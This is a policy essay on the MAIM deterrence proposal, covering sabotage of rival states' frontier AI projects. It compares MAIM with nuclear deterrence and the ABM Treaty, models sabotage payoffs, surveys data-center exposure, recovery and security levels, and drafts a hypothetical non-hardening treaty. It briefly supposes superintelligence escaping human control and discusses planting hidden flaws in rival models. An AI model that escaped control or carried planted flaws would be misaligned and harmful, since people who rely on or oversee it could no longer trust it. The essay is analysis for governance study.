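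An exchange of hostages also works badly if one side cares much less about its own hostage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that a state losing the race might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen. The exposure of its own, weaker project would then do little to deter it from attacking. Mueller accepts that deliberate vulnerability might reassure a rival, but he writes that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure," and he advises states to minimize apparent vulnerabilities that could invite an attack.

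An AI project probably resembles a city at some times and a missile at others. A data center that serves customers and trains ordinary models is like a city, a valuable asset that no rival urgently needs to destroy. If its owner starts a recursion there, with AI developing better AI, it becomes more like a missile, because rivals have reason to destroy it immediately. Exposure to sabotage should therefore do the most good while superintelligence is far off and the most harm when a state is getting close to it, which is also when a crisis is most likely.

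### Retaliation and prevention

The nuclear standoff and MAIM also differ in what provokes a response and in what the response is supposed to achieve:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | Progress toward superintelligence |
| Timing | After the attack | Before the rival gains its advantage |
| Purpose of the threatened act | To punish the attacker | To make the project fail |

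Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work: a clear red line, visible attacks, a known attacker, retaliatory forces that survive an attack, retaliation that almost certainly succeeds, weapons that are hard to lose control of, and a shared understanding of all this. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these and may lack the other three. The missing red line is the most basic problem, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable but AI progress is gradual. A state could approach superintelligence in steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack, which they call a "salami slicing problem."

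*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a similar contrast mathematically, by calculating how large the prize must be before a state does better by moving than by waiting. In a nuclear standoff, this threshold rises with the damage that retaliation would cause, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of an AGI race, no credible second strike exists and waiting does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the threshold stays the same however severe the catastrophe would be. MAIM is an attempt to supply the missing deterrent through the threat of sabotage.

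Hendrycks and Khoja argued in September 2025 that MAIM should not be judged by such tests from nuclear deterrence, because it depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. A state would disrupt a project it saw as an imminent threat, whether or not anyone had attacked, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a developer even if the developer never learns who was responsible. They add that mutual assured destruction has succeeded even though events have strained its assumptions.

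They are partly right. A government loses a sabotaged training run whether or not it can name the culprit, and an anonymous saboteur is less likely to suffer reprisals. But they also want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government that cannot distinguish sabotage from a hardware fault, or a Chinese operation from a Russian one, will have trouble understanding that warning.

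Hendrycks and Khoja are also generous in calling maiming attacks "preemption." Mueller uses that word for striking an enemy who is about to strike, and calls an attack preventive if a state prefers to fight now because it expects to do worse later. Most maiming attacks would be preventive by this definition. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer, as they argue elsewhere in the essay, that a bid for dominance through superintelligence may itself count as an act of war, but few governments have accepted that yet.

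### What remains of the treaty analogy

The main argument for the ABM Treaty was that it kept each side able to retaliate. If MAIM does not depend on retaliation, that argument does not support it. In that case, critics may be wrong to hold MAIM to nuclear standards, but its supporters also can't cite the treaty as evidence that exposure is stabilizing.

An AI project may have more in common with the missile defense that the treaty restricted. Strategists feared a nationwide defense because its owner might escape retaliation, and Hendrycks and Khoja fear superintelligence partly for the same reason. On this reading, the closest AI counterpart to the treaty would be a ban on the intelligence recursion. A ban on hardening data centers would be like forbidding both sides to guard the construction site of a banned missile defense, a rule the treaty never contained.

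The analogy still has some value as a warning that a purely protective measure can frighten a rival. In the ABM Treaty, two hostile governments agreed to limit such a measure.

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention precedents that fit their proposal better because they involve prevention. After 1945, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had atomic weapons, and in the early 1960s Americans debated whether to stop China's nuclear program. Neither case is encouraging for deterrence, since the United States attacked neither program, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and China in 1964.

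### A simple model of sabotage

MAIM works mainly by denial, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how often sabotage would succeed. A small model with arbitrary numbers illustrates why. One state decides whether to race for superintelligence, and a rival decides whether to sabotage the project.

- *p* is the probability that sabotage stops the project.
- *G* is what the racing state gains, compared with holding back, if its project survives.
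- *C* is what it loses, compared with holding back, if sabotage succeeds.
- *D* is the harm to the rival that successful sabotage prevents.
- *E* is what an attempt at sabotage costs the rival, including the risk of reprisals.

A state that expects sabotage will race if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pC*. The rival will sabotage the project if *pD* is greater than *E*.

Suppose *G* = 100, *C* = 25, *D* = 100 and *E* = 30. Racing stops being worthwhile when *p* reaches *G*/(*G* + *C*), which is 100/125, or 0.8. Sabotage becomes worthwhile when *p* passes *E*/*D*, which is 30/100, or 0.3.

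| Chance that sabotage works | What the racing state does | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Races | Leaves the project alone |
| Between 0.3 and 0.8 | Races | Attacks |
| Above 0.8 | Holds back | Has nothing to attack |

The middle row is the worst for the two states combined. Their payoffs sum to zero in an undisturbed race, where one gains 100 and the other loses 100, and also when the race is deterred. In the middle row, they together lose 30 on every attack and another 25 if it succeeds. Their combined expected loss rises from 37.5 at *p* = 0.3 to almost 50 just below *p* = 0.8, where sabotage is nearly reliable enough to deter the race.

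So partial exposure may be the worst case. If so, whether hardening helps depends on how exposed a project already is. Lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.6 turns a deterred race into one under attack, which is what supporters of MAIM fear, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.2 ends the attacks.

Higher stakes widen the middle range. If *G* is 1,000, racing is deterred only when *p* is above about 0.976. The rival would presumably have more to fear as well. If *D* is also 1,000, sabotage is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.03, and almost every level of exposure leads to a race under attack. This is awkward for the proposal, which starts from the claim that the stakes are enormous.

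The threshold also depends heavily on *C*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the program either way. In that case *C* is close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage would deter. Mueller argues more generally that denial works poorly when a state loses little by trying, because even bad odds are then worth taking. Nuclear retaliation is at the other extreme. With *G* = 100 and *C* = 10,000, a 1 percent chance of suffering it is enough to deter.

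The city comparison gives supporters of MAIM a good answer to the objection. A state that gives up the recursion can still develop AI by slower methods. Suppose that those methods would bring it 80 of the original 100, and that sabotage would destroy this too. The state would then be risking 105 to gain another 20, and racing would stop being worthwhile at *p* = 0.16. That is below the point at which the rival would attack, so the middle range disappears. The answer is weaker if the recursion would bring far more than the slower methods. If the recursion would bring 1,000 and the slower methods still 80, the threshold is back at about 0.9.

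Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful without stopping every race, because threats against the riskiest methods might steer a determined state toward safer ones. They doubt that a state would race at all costs if it expected a strong response.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- Both states may be racing, and each can sabotage the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if both sides have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage.
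- Neither government knows *p*. If the true figure is 0.9 but the racing state believes it is 0.5, the state races and the rival attacks, even though the project is exposed enough for deterrence to work.
- Sabotage is more than one roll of the dice. A rival would have to detect the project in time, decide to act, gain access, do lasting damage and prevent a quick recovery. If each of these five steps succeeds nine times in ten, the whole attempt works only 59 percent of the time. On the other hand, a rival could try again, or steal the model and narrow the gap that way.
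- Hardening can raise *E* as well as lower *p*, if it leaves missiles as the only means likely to work.
- Superintelligence might escape control and harm people whom neither government counts. At *p* = 0.5, a race under attack is better for the world than an undisturbed one if this uncounted harm exceeds 85.

The last omission matters most to anyone who expects developers to lose control. Such a person might accept a considerable risk of conflict for a chance to stop the project.

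### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

In the model, the rival never considers trusting the racing state to use its advantage peacefully. The theory of preventive war explains why such trust is hard even when both sides want to avoid a fight. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, an argument the political scientist James Fearon put in its standard form in 1995.

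Another example with arbitrary numbers shows how this can lead to war. Two states are dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it and would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won, so fighting now is worth 40 to each. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 55 for the rising state and 45 for its rival. But suppose the rising state will soon have a 90 percent chance of winning. War would then be worth 80 to it, so it would accept no less than 80 in a settlement, which leaves at most 20 for its rival. The rival can foresee this, so it fights now, while fighting is worth 40. The rising state would gladly promise the 45, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. It could avoid the war only by giving its rival enough in advance or by finding a way to bind itself.

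*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this theory to a United States that might obtain powerful AI well before anyone else. It describes two obstacles to reassuring other countries. Penalties that restrain a government today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could act restrained until it had that advantage. The government's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or power changes the current ones. Breaking a public promise would have to carry a penalty larger than the gains from dominating everyone else, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

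Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about cases where the adversary is uncertain. The adversary may doubt that AI can deliver such an advantage, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other governments. It may also expect to catch up later. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence but not considering how a state might earn that trust.

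This theory offers a better argument for exposure than the ABM Treaty does. A rising state that cannot make a believable promise can still leave its rival the means to stop it. But the promise to stay exposed has the same weakness as the promise it replaces, because if superintelligence greatly improves a state's defenses, the state can end its exposure as soon as it has succeeded. Mueller says that vulnerability reassures rivals only if they believe they will be able to punish later misbehavior severely enough to deter it. An exposed data center gives rivals this ability during development, but perhaps not afterward.

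*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also draws on theories of preventive war. The paper cites Dale Copeland, a political scientist who argues that great powers tend to start major wars when they expect a steep decline. It also cites a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on preventive attacks in an AI race. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme, for thinking such attacks likely, and Burdette and colleagues at the other.

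Fearon himself is skeptical that AI would cause the shift in power that the argument requires. In his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. A disarming first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test realistically. The target could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or hide warheads inside the attacker's territory. If missile defenses improved, the target would deliver bombs in other ways, such as smuggling them. He points out that nuclear weapons keep North Korea quite safe from invasion despite its tiny economy.

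If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI would be unpleasant but survivable, and the case for preventive sabotage becomes much weaker. In the model, if *D* falls from 100 to 30 while *E* stays at 30, even sabotage that is certain to succeed only breaks even, so sabotage is never worthwhile. But a leader who believes AI will make a rival invincible may attack even if Fearon is right. Mueller therefore advises a state that leads the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival is already insecure. MAIM depends on governments taking that potential seriously enough to make threats over it, but the same belief gives them a stronger reason to race.

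## How easily AI projects can be stopped today

In the model of sabotage, deterrence held only when an attack was very likely to succeed. Nobody knows how likely success is, because no government has openly tried to disable a rival's frontier AI project. The evidence that a capable state could delay such a project is much stronger than the evidence that it could stop one. This evidence covers how exposed AI projects are, how quickly they could recover, and what happened when states attacked each other's nuclear programs.

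### How concentrated the hardware is

A frontier training run uses many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so developers prefer to put them on one site with very fast connections. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), such a site uses too much power and land to stay hidden from satellites or from anyone monitoring the electricity grid. Its chips also produce a lot of heat, and most of the cooling equipment is outdoors. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the growth of AI, searches satellite images for large fans, rows of backup generators and electrical substations, according to its *Methodology*.

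At the end of 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centers. Their computing hardware could draw 15.7 gigawatts, and cooling and other equipment brought the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The table lists the five sites with the most power, plus a large Chinese site described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It gives computing capacity as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

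| Site | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

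The sites are very large, as supporters of MAIM say, but there are more of them than those supporters suggest. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though it could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Colossus 2 has about 8 percent of the power in the database. That would be roughly 4 percent of the world total, and the top five sites together would have about 13 percent.

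National shares are only a little higher. In the 500-system dataset of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance and China had 15 percent. If the American share is still similar, Colossus 2 holds about 5 percent of the country's capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the Chinese total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Horinger would hold about 3 percent of that total. A rival that disabled any one of these sites would leave most of its host country's AI hardware running.

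A single developer can be much more exposed than its country. In Epoch AI's June 2026 list of sites and their users, one site held about half of the capacity attributed to Anthropic, excluding Colossus 2, which Anthropic shares with others. Google DeepMind's largest site held only about a sixth of its total. The list is incomplete, and companies often keep their rental deals secret, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that losing its largest site might cripple one company and barely slow another.

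Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. This makes it easier for an intelligence agency to know which companies to watch, but it doesn't mean their data centers are close together.

The supply of new chips is the most fragile part of an AI project. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Nobody could replace either quickly. But a state that cut off the supply would only prevent growth, since installed chips would keep working, and it might lose its own supply too. Preventing growth would still set a project back, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

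### The cost of burying a data center

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and that moving underground is impractical. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried site would take three to five times as long to build and cost "several hundreds of billions" of dollars. They give no source for either figure.

The estimated construction time makes burying a data center look very unattractive. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If an ordinary site takes 18 months, a buried one would take four and a half to seven and a half years. Even if the growth of the largest sites slowed to half its recent pace, the record after four and a half years would be about 14 times higher than when digging began. The owner would have to plan for chips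 that nobody had designed yet, and Hendrycks and colleagues say enlarging the site later would be prohibitively difficult.

The cost estimate is harder to believe for a site of today's size. Epoch puts the cost of an above-ground data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Colossus 2 would therefore cost about $47 billion, including $15 billion for construction. Burial shouldn't change the price of the chips, so construction would have to cost about 11 times as much underground as above ground for the total to reach even $200 billion.

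A five-gigawatt data center would cost $190 billion above ground, or $310 billion if burying it tripled the construction costs. So the estimate is reasonable for the data centers that developers might want in several years, but most of that money would go to the data center itself. Burial might add $120 billion, which is a great deal for a company but probably not for a government that believes its survival is at stake.

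Smaller computers already run underground. Norway's national supercomputer Olivia, which opened in 2025 in a former mine, has a few hundred AI chips and uses cold water from a fjord. No developer is known to train frontier models underground, and doing so would offer little protection against hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a rival could sabotage the project during its long construction.

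### Restarting and rebuilding

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that sabotage would probably slow a project without stopping it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training. They would probably notice interference and resume training from the last good saved copy.

Developers already recover from interruptions routinely. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, but still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. An attacker who only crashes a training run therefore causes a problem that engineers have largely solved.

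Saved copies help less if the damage is subtle or physical. Interference that nobody notices for two months can waste two months of work, and a copy is useless without chips to run it on. Delaney suggests that China could also plant hidden flaws in American models, or simply claim that it had. The project would finish on schedule, but the government might not dare to use the result for military purposes.

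Abecassis's next objection is that the hardware differs between sites and belongs to different organizations. An attack that worked against one operator might fail against another, and other operators could protect themselves while it spread, by turning off the power if necessary. The table's five largest sites by power have five different owners, and they don't all use the same chips, since Amazon relies heavily on its own.

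He also draws on tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies in an imagined AI race. In two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept progressing, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he calls this "obviously a limited sample".

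These exercises are weak evidence about what sabotage can do. The organizers set how much damage an attack causes, either directly or through the rules, so the result largely reflects their assumptions. They also have a reason not to let the first cyberattack end the race, since that would end the game early. The exercises are better evidence about how people behave. Players who expected retaliation still chose covert sabotage, and the victims chose to continue. Even that is uncertain, because players don't face the risk of war that real leaders would.

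If a state went further and destroyed a data center, the owner would have to rebuild or move. Rebuilding a large site would take perhaps one to two years, and replacing the chips would cost about twice as much as replacing everything else. Moving would be faster. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could transfer training to other facilities, and most developers have some capacity that normally serves customers. A determined government could take over that capacity or another company's.

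An attacker may only need to cause a delay. Delaney counts an attack as effective if it sets American AI development back by at least six months. In 2025, he and Wildeford thought China was about six months behind, so a delay of that length might have let China catch up. That would be enough for a rival that fears being outpaced, but it would do little for one that fears humans losing control of superintelligence, unless that rival kept attacking or used the time to negotiate. Whether the prospect of a delay would deter a state from racing is a separate question.

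### The record against nuclear programs

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of an AI project to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2009. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Abecassis says it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, similarly estimated in 2010 that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of nearly 9,000 centrifuges.

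The effect on Iran's schedule is disputed. American officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that the wider campaign of cyberattacks had cost Iran 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher then at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence for a serious setback was thin, because Iran's ability to enrich uranium had grown over the period. Both could be right if the program would have grown even faster without the worm.

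Israel's air attack on Iraq in June 1981 was far more destructive. It wrecked Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Supporters of the strike say it kept Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the program had been drifting and that the attack gave it urgency. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who had worked on the program, later said that it grew from 400 people to 7,000, although other experts have questioned his reliability. The program ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept inspections.

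In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The United States dropped twelve of its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain. President Trump said that the attack had "obliterated" the sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked early assessment that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, so they evidently did not think the first attack had been enough.

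Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 is the best example of a strike that stopped a program. Syria never rebuilt the reactor. But Syria had depended on that one reactor and on North Korean help, while Iraq and Iran had their own scientists and more than one way to continue.

The leading AI powers are more like Iraq and Iran in this respect. They have thousands of skilled researchers and many sites, and a trained model is even easier to move than a stock of uranium. But a delay probably does more damage to an AI project than to a nuclear one, because a bomb is almost as useful two years late, while a model may be obsolete by then. An attacker who can cause repeated delays might therefore keep a rival behind indefinitely, though it would have to keep finding ways in, and each attack would risk escalating the conflict.

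### What could end the exposure

Developers could spread training over many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" for training across several of one company's data centers, and "decentralised" for training over the internet without central control. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results, which normally requires a very fast connection. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, so a slower connection is enough.

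Frontier developers already spread training across several data centers, as Google did with Gemini models and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin so that they can work on the same job. But these sites are already huge, and the companies combine them to get more computing power than any one place can supply. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the Wisconsin site alone will reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A saboteur would have more sites to attack, but each would still be easy to find.

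Decentralized training is much further from the frontier. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used computers scattered around the world to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model built on an existing one. The company trained the model's larger successor on an ordinary cluster of 512 chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the view that it is "unclear to what extent low-communication training can keep up with the frontier", but warns that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade.

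Spreading a project across several sites protects it only if the remaining sites can carry on after one is lost. If ten equal sites share a training run and any nine can continue, losing one slows the run by about a tenth. If all ten must stay synchronized, losing one stops the run until engineers reorganize it. More sites also mean more staff and more connections for a spy or hacker to exploit, so spreading out can make a project safer from missiles but easier to infiltrate.

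An intelligence recursion might be easier to spread across several sites than a single training run. Its automated researchers would perform many separate experiments, and many of these could run in different places with little communication. The most worrying kind of project may therefore be less concentrated than current training practice suggests.

More efficient algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given capability. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs a million H100-equivalents today would need 125,000 in two years. If it used as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2, it would draw about 105 megawatts, close to the size below which Epoch has trouble finding sites.

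In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3, which rivaled leading American models of the time on many tests, with only 2,048 chips. A cluster that size needs a few megawatts and could fit in an unremarkable building. Frontier developers all use better algorithms too, but so far they have used the savings to train more ambitious models and have kept building larger sites. Efficiency has therefore done more to help developers close behind the frontier hide their projects than to help the leaders hide theirs.

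A state probably could not conceal a full-size frontier project for long now. Using mostly public sources, Epoch followed Horinger from the clearing of the land in October 2023, and it judged which buildings were working partly from moving fans and water vapor. An intelligence agency could presumably do better. Hiding the equivalent of Colossus 2 in 50-megawatt pieces would take about 25 sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that monitoring heat and electricity would not reveal pieces below a regulator's threshold, which would leave inspectors to rely on network traffic and in-person visits.

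Some data centers already reveal little from the outside. Amazon's standard ones have no obvious external cooling fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. No concealed frontier project has been discovered, but that doesn't rule out a well-hidden one.

Putting data centers in orbit is the most speculative way to make AI projects harder to sabotage. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 GPU and used it to train a very small language model. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centers. All frontier training still happens on the ground. Orbital data centers would not depend on a local power grid, and intruders could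 not walk in. But rivals can easily track satellites, and several countries have shown that they can destroy them.

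## What an agreement not to harden would require

Smaller training runs or better security could end AI projects' exposure to sabotage, so states that want it to last would need a way to preserve it. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not specify the terms of the formal understandings it proposes, but the commenter who defended the proposal beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article thinks states should work to preserve mutual vulnerability even as the technology changes. If training no longer needed huge data centers, states might agree to concentrate their computing hardware anyway.

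An agreement not to harden AI projects would require companies to keep their hardware together even after this stopped making commercial sense, because spreading it out would make it harder to attack. This would be a much stranger duty than anything in the ABM Treaty, under which two governments agreed not to build a missile defense that barely worked.

### What states would give up

According to the commenter, a state could subvert the regime by hardening and dispersing its hardware, concealing its progress, or threatening all-out retaliation for a maiming attack. The table also includes air defense and information security, with estimates of how quickly a state could adopt each measure.

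| Measure | Time to adopt | Visible to rivals? | Ordinary reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burying data centers | Several years | Yes | Few |
| Dedicated air defense | Days or weeks | Yes | Terrorist drones |
| Dispersal over many sites | Months to years | Partly | Electricity, nearby customers |
| Concealment | From the start of construction | No, if it works | Trade secrets |
| Top-level information security | Several years | Barely | Theft and crime |
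| Threats of all-out retaliation | One speech | Yes | Deterring any serious attack |

Burying data centers would be the easiest form of hardening to ban, because it is slow, satellites can watch the digging, and few companies have another reason to do it. Air defense is also visible, but an army can drive a missile battery to a data center in days, so rivals would have little warning if a state broke the ban in a crisis. Rivals would find it hard to tell banned dispersal or information security measures from ordinary business.

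The commenter calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considers it a plausible but destabilizing option for a state. The threat protects a data center without changing anything at the site. In the earlier model of sabotage, a rival attacks if *pD*, the chance of success times the harm prevented, is greater than *E*, the cost of the attempt. Burying the data center lowers *p*, and threatening retaliation raises *E*. Suppose *D* is 100 and a nuclear war would cost the rival 10,000. Even a 1 percent chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war adds 100 to *E*, which is enough to rule out an attack that is certain to succeed.

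The United States has already made a threat of this kind. Wildeford and Delaney point out that its 2018 nuclear posture review, a statement of nuclear policy, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. It is hard to believe that a president would start a nuclear war over a ruined training run, but the example shows that such a threat could deter a rival even if the rival thought a nuclear response unlikely. An agreement could include a promise not to make such threats. Nobody could enforce that promise, since a government could renew the threat in an afternoon, and a rival might assume an unstated threat existed anyway.

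### An AI version of the ABM Treaty

The draft below illustrates what an AI counterpart to the main articles of the 1972 treaty might look like. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are arbitrary.

1. **General ban.** Neither party will protect a frontier AI project from being disabled by the other, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. A frontier AI project is any training run or automated AI research that uses more than 50,000 H100-equivalents.
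2. **Permitted protection.** Owners may use fences, guards, defenses against small drones, and information security that stops criminals. Each party may also fortify one military computing site of up to 5,000 H100-equivalents.
3. **Banned basing.** No frontier AI project may operate underground, at sea, in orbit or on a military base, or use more than five sites.
4. **Other defenses.** Neither party will station defenses against missiles or aircraft within 100 kilometers of a frontier AI project.
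5. **Monitoring.** Neither party will interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal a frontier AI project from them.
6. **Consultation.** A standing commission will hear complaints and adjust the limits as technology changes.
7. **Withdrawal.** Either party may leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardize its supreme interests.

One problem with the general ban is that private companies own many of the data centers. In 1972 the two governments owned every interceptor they agreed to limit. The US government would have to forbid companies such as Amazon and Microsoft from protecting buildings that cost tens of billions of dollars. Many of these sites also handle data for banks and hospitals, which have legal duties to keep it safe. If China disabled a site, someone would have to pay for the damage, and commercial insurance commonly excludes acts of war. American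 companies also use data centers in Europe and the Gulf states, whose governments would not have agreed to let anyone attack buildings on their territory.

Inspectors also could not check compliance by counting, as they can with a limit of 100 interceptors, because no instrument measures whether a rival could disable a project. The parties could list forbidden measures, as the draft does in places, but the list would go out of date. The ABM Treaty had the same problem on a smaller scale. In an agreed statement attached to it, the governments promised to discuss limits on defenses that used new physical principles, and in the 1980s Americans argued bitterly over whether the treaty already restricted testing them.

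The hardware threshold would become outdated even faster. If algorithms keep improving at the rate described earlier, a project that needs 50,000 H100-equivalents today will need 6,250 in two years. A reader of Delaney's essay calculates that if efficiency improves about threefold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $4 million in five years. The reader expects it to become easy for the United States to hide the hardware for such a run. The commission would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered thousands of ordinary businesses.

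The five-site limit would restrict companies that spread out their hardware for reasons unrelated to sabotage. They build where they can get electricity, place some hardware near customers to answer quickly, and use several locations to protect against storms and power failures. A developer that linked a sixth site to finish a model on time would violate the agreement, and a rival might think the developer's state was preparing to race.

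Defenses against terrorists are an easier problem. A gun that shoots down small drones is little use against a ballistic missile, so the parties could set limits on range and speed, much as the ABM Treaty distinguished strategic defenses from ordinary air defense. The 100-kilometer rule would be harder to apply. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and it lies next to Washington, which the United States would not leave without air defenses. If Golden Dome worked, it would protect data centers along with everything else. A ban on defenses dedicated to data centers would not prevent this. The parties would have to ban national missile defenses too, which would amount to reviving the ABM Treaty.

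The monitoring article works for large buildings, at least while they remain easy to see from above. The ABM Treaty did not require either side to change its existing construction practices to make satellite monitoring easier. A similar exemption would probably let Amazon keep building data centers with no external fans, and satellite images already reveal very little about those.

The consultative body would face a problem that the original commission did not. When the Americans complained about the radar at Krasnoyarsk, they lost nothing by revealing that they had seen it. A state complaining that a rival's computers had become too secure would have to explain how it knew, and might have to reveal which method of attack no longer worked. The rival could then look for traces of that method and protect its other systems against it, so each side would have good reason to withhold its most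 serious complaints.

Giving notice of withdrawal could also provoke an attack. In 1972 neither side had much cause to attack if the other gave notice, since a national missile defense would have taken years to build. A state that gave notice under an AI treaty would be announcing that it intended to protect its project while leaving it exposed for six more months. Its rivals would have strong reason to attack in that time, during which the computing capacity of the largest site would grow by about 80 percent at the recent rate. A government that wanted to leave would therefore do better to cheat secretly than to give notice.

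### The levels of information security

Information security is the hardest part of any such agreement, because almost everyone already wants more of it. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the kind of attack each should stop, and describes the attacks by the people, time and money a typical operation would involve.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical operation |
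|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

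Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a RAND report that the security company's chief executive co-wrote. According to the summary, RAND identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. Lisa Thiergart, who directs the SL5 Task Force at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, said in the talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops.

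Hendrycks prefers SL3 or SL4 to SL5, and sums this up as "terrorist-proof" rather than "superpower-proof" security. He and his colleagues consider it implausible that AI companies could make themselves superpower-proof. Some companies have drawn a similar line. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and terrorist organizations, but not state programs that specifically targeted it.

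RAND defines SL4 as enough security to stop the standard operations of leading state agencies, so it would keep out much more than terrorists. An American project at SL4 would still be vulnerable to China if China made the attack a top priority, as it presumably would if it feared superintelligence. Less capable states might be able to sabotage the project only with missiles. SL4 could therefore preserve mutual vulnerability between the United States and China but remove it for other states.

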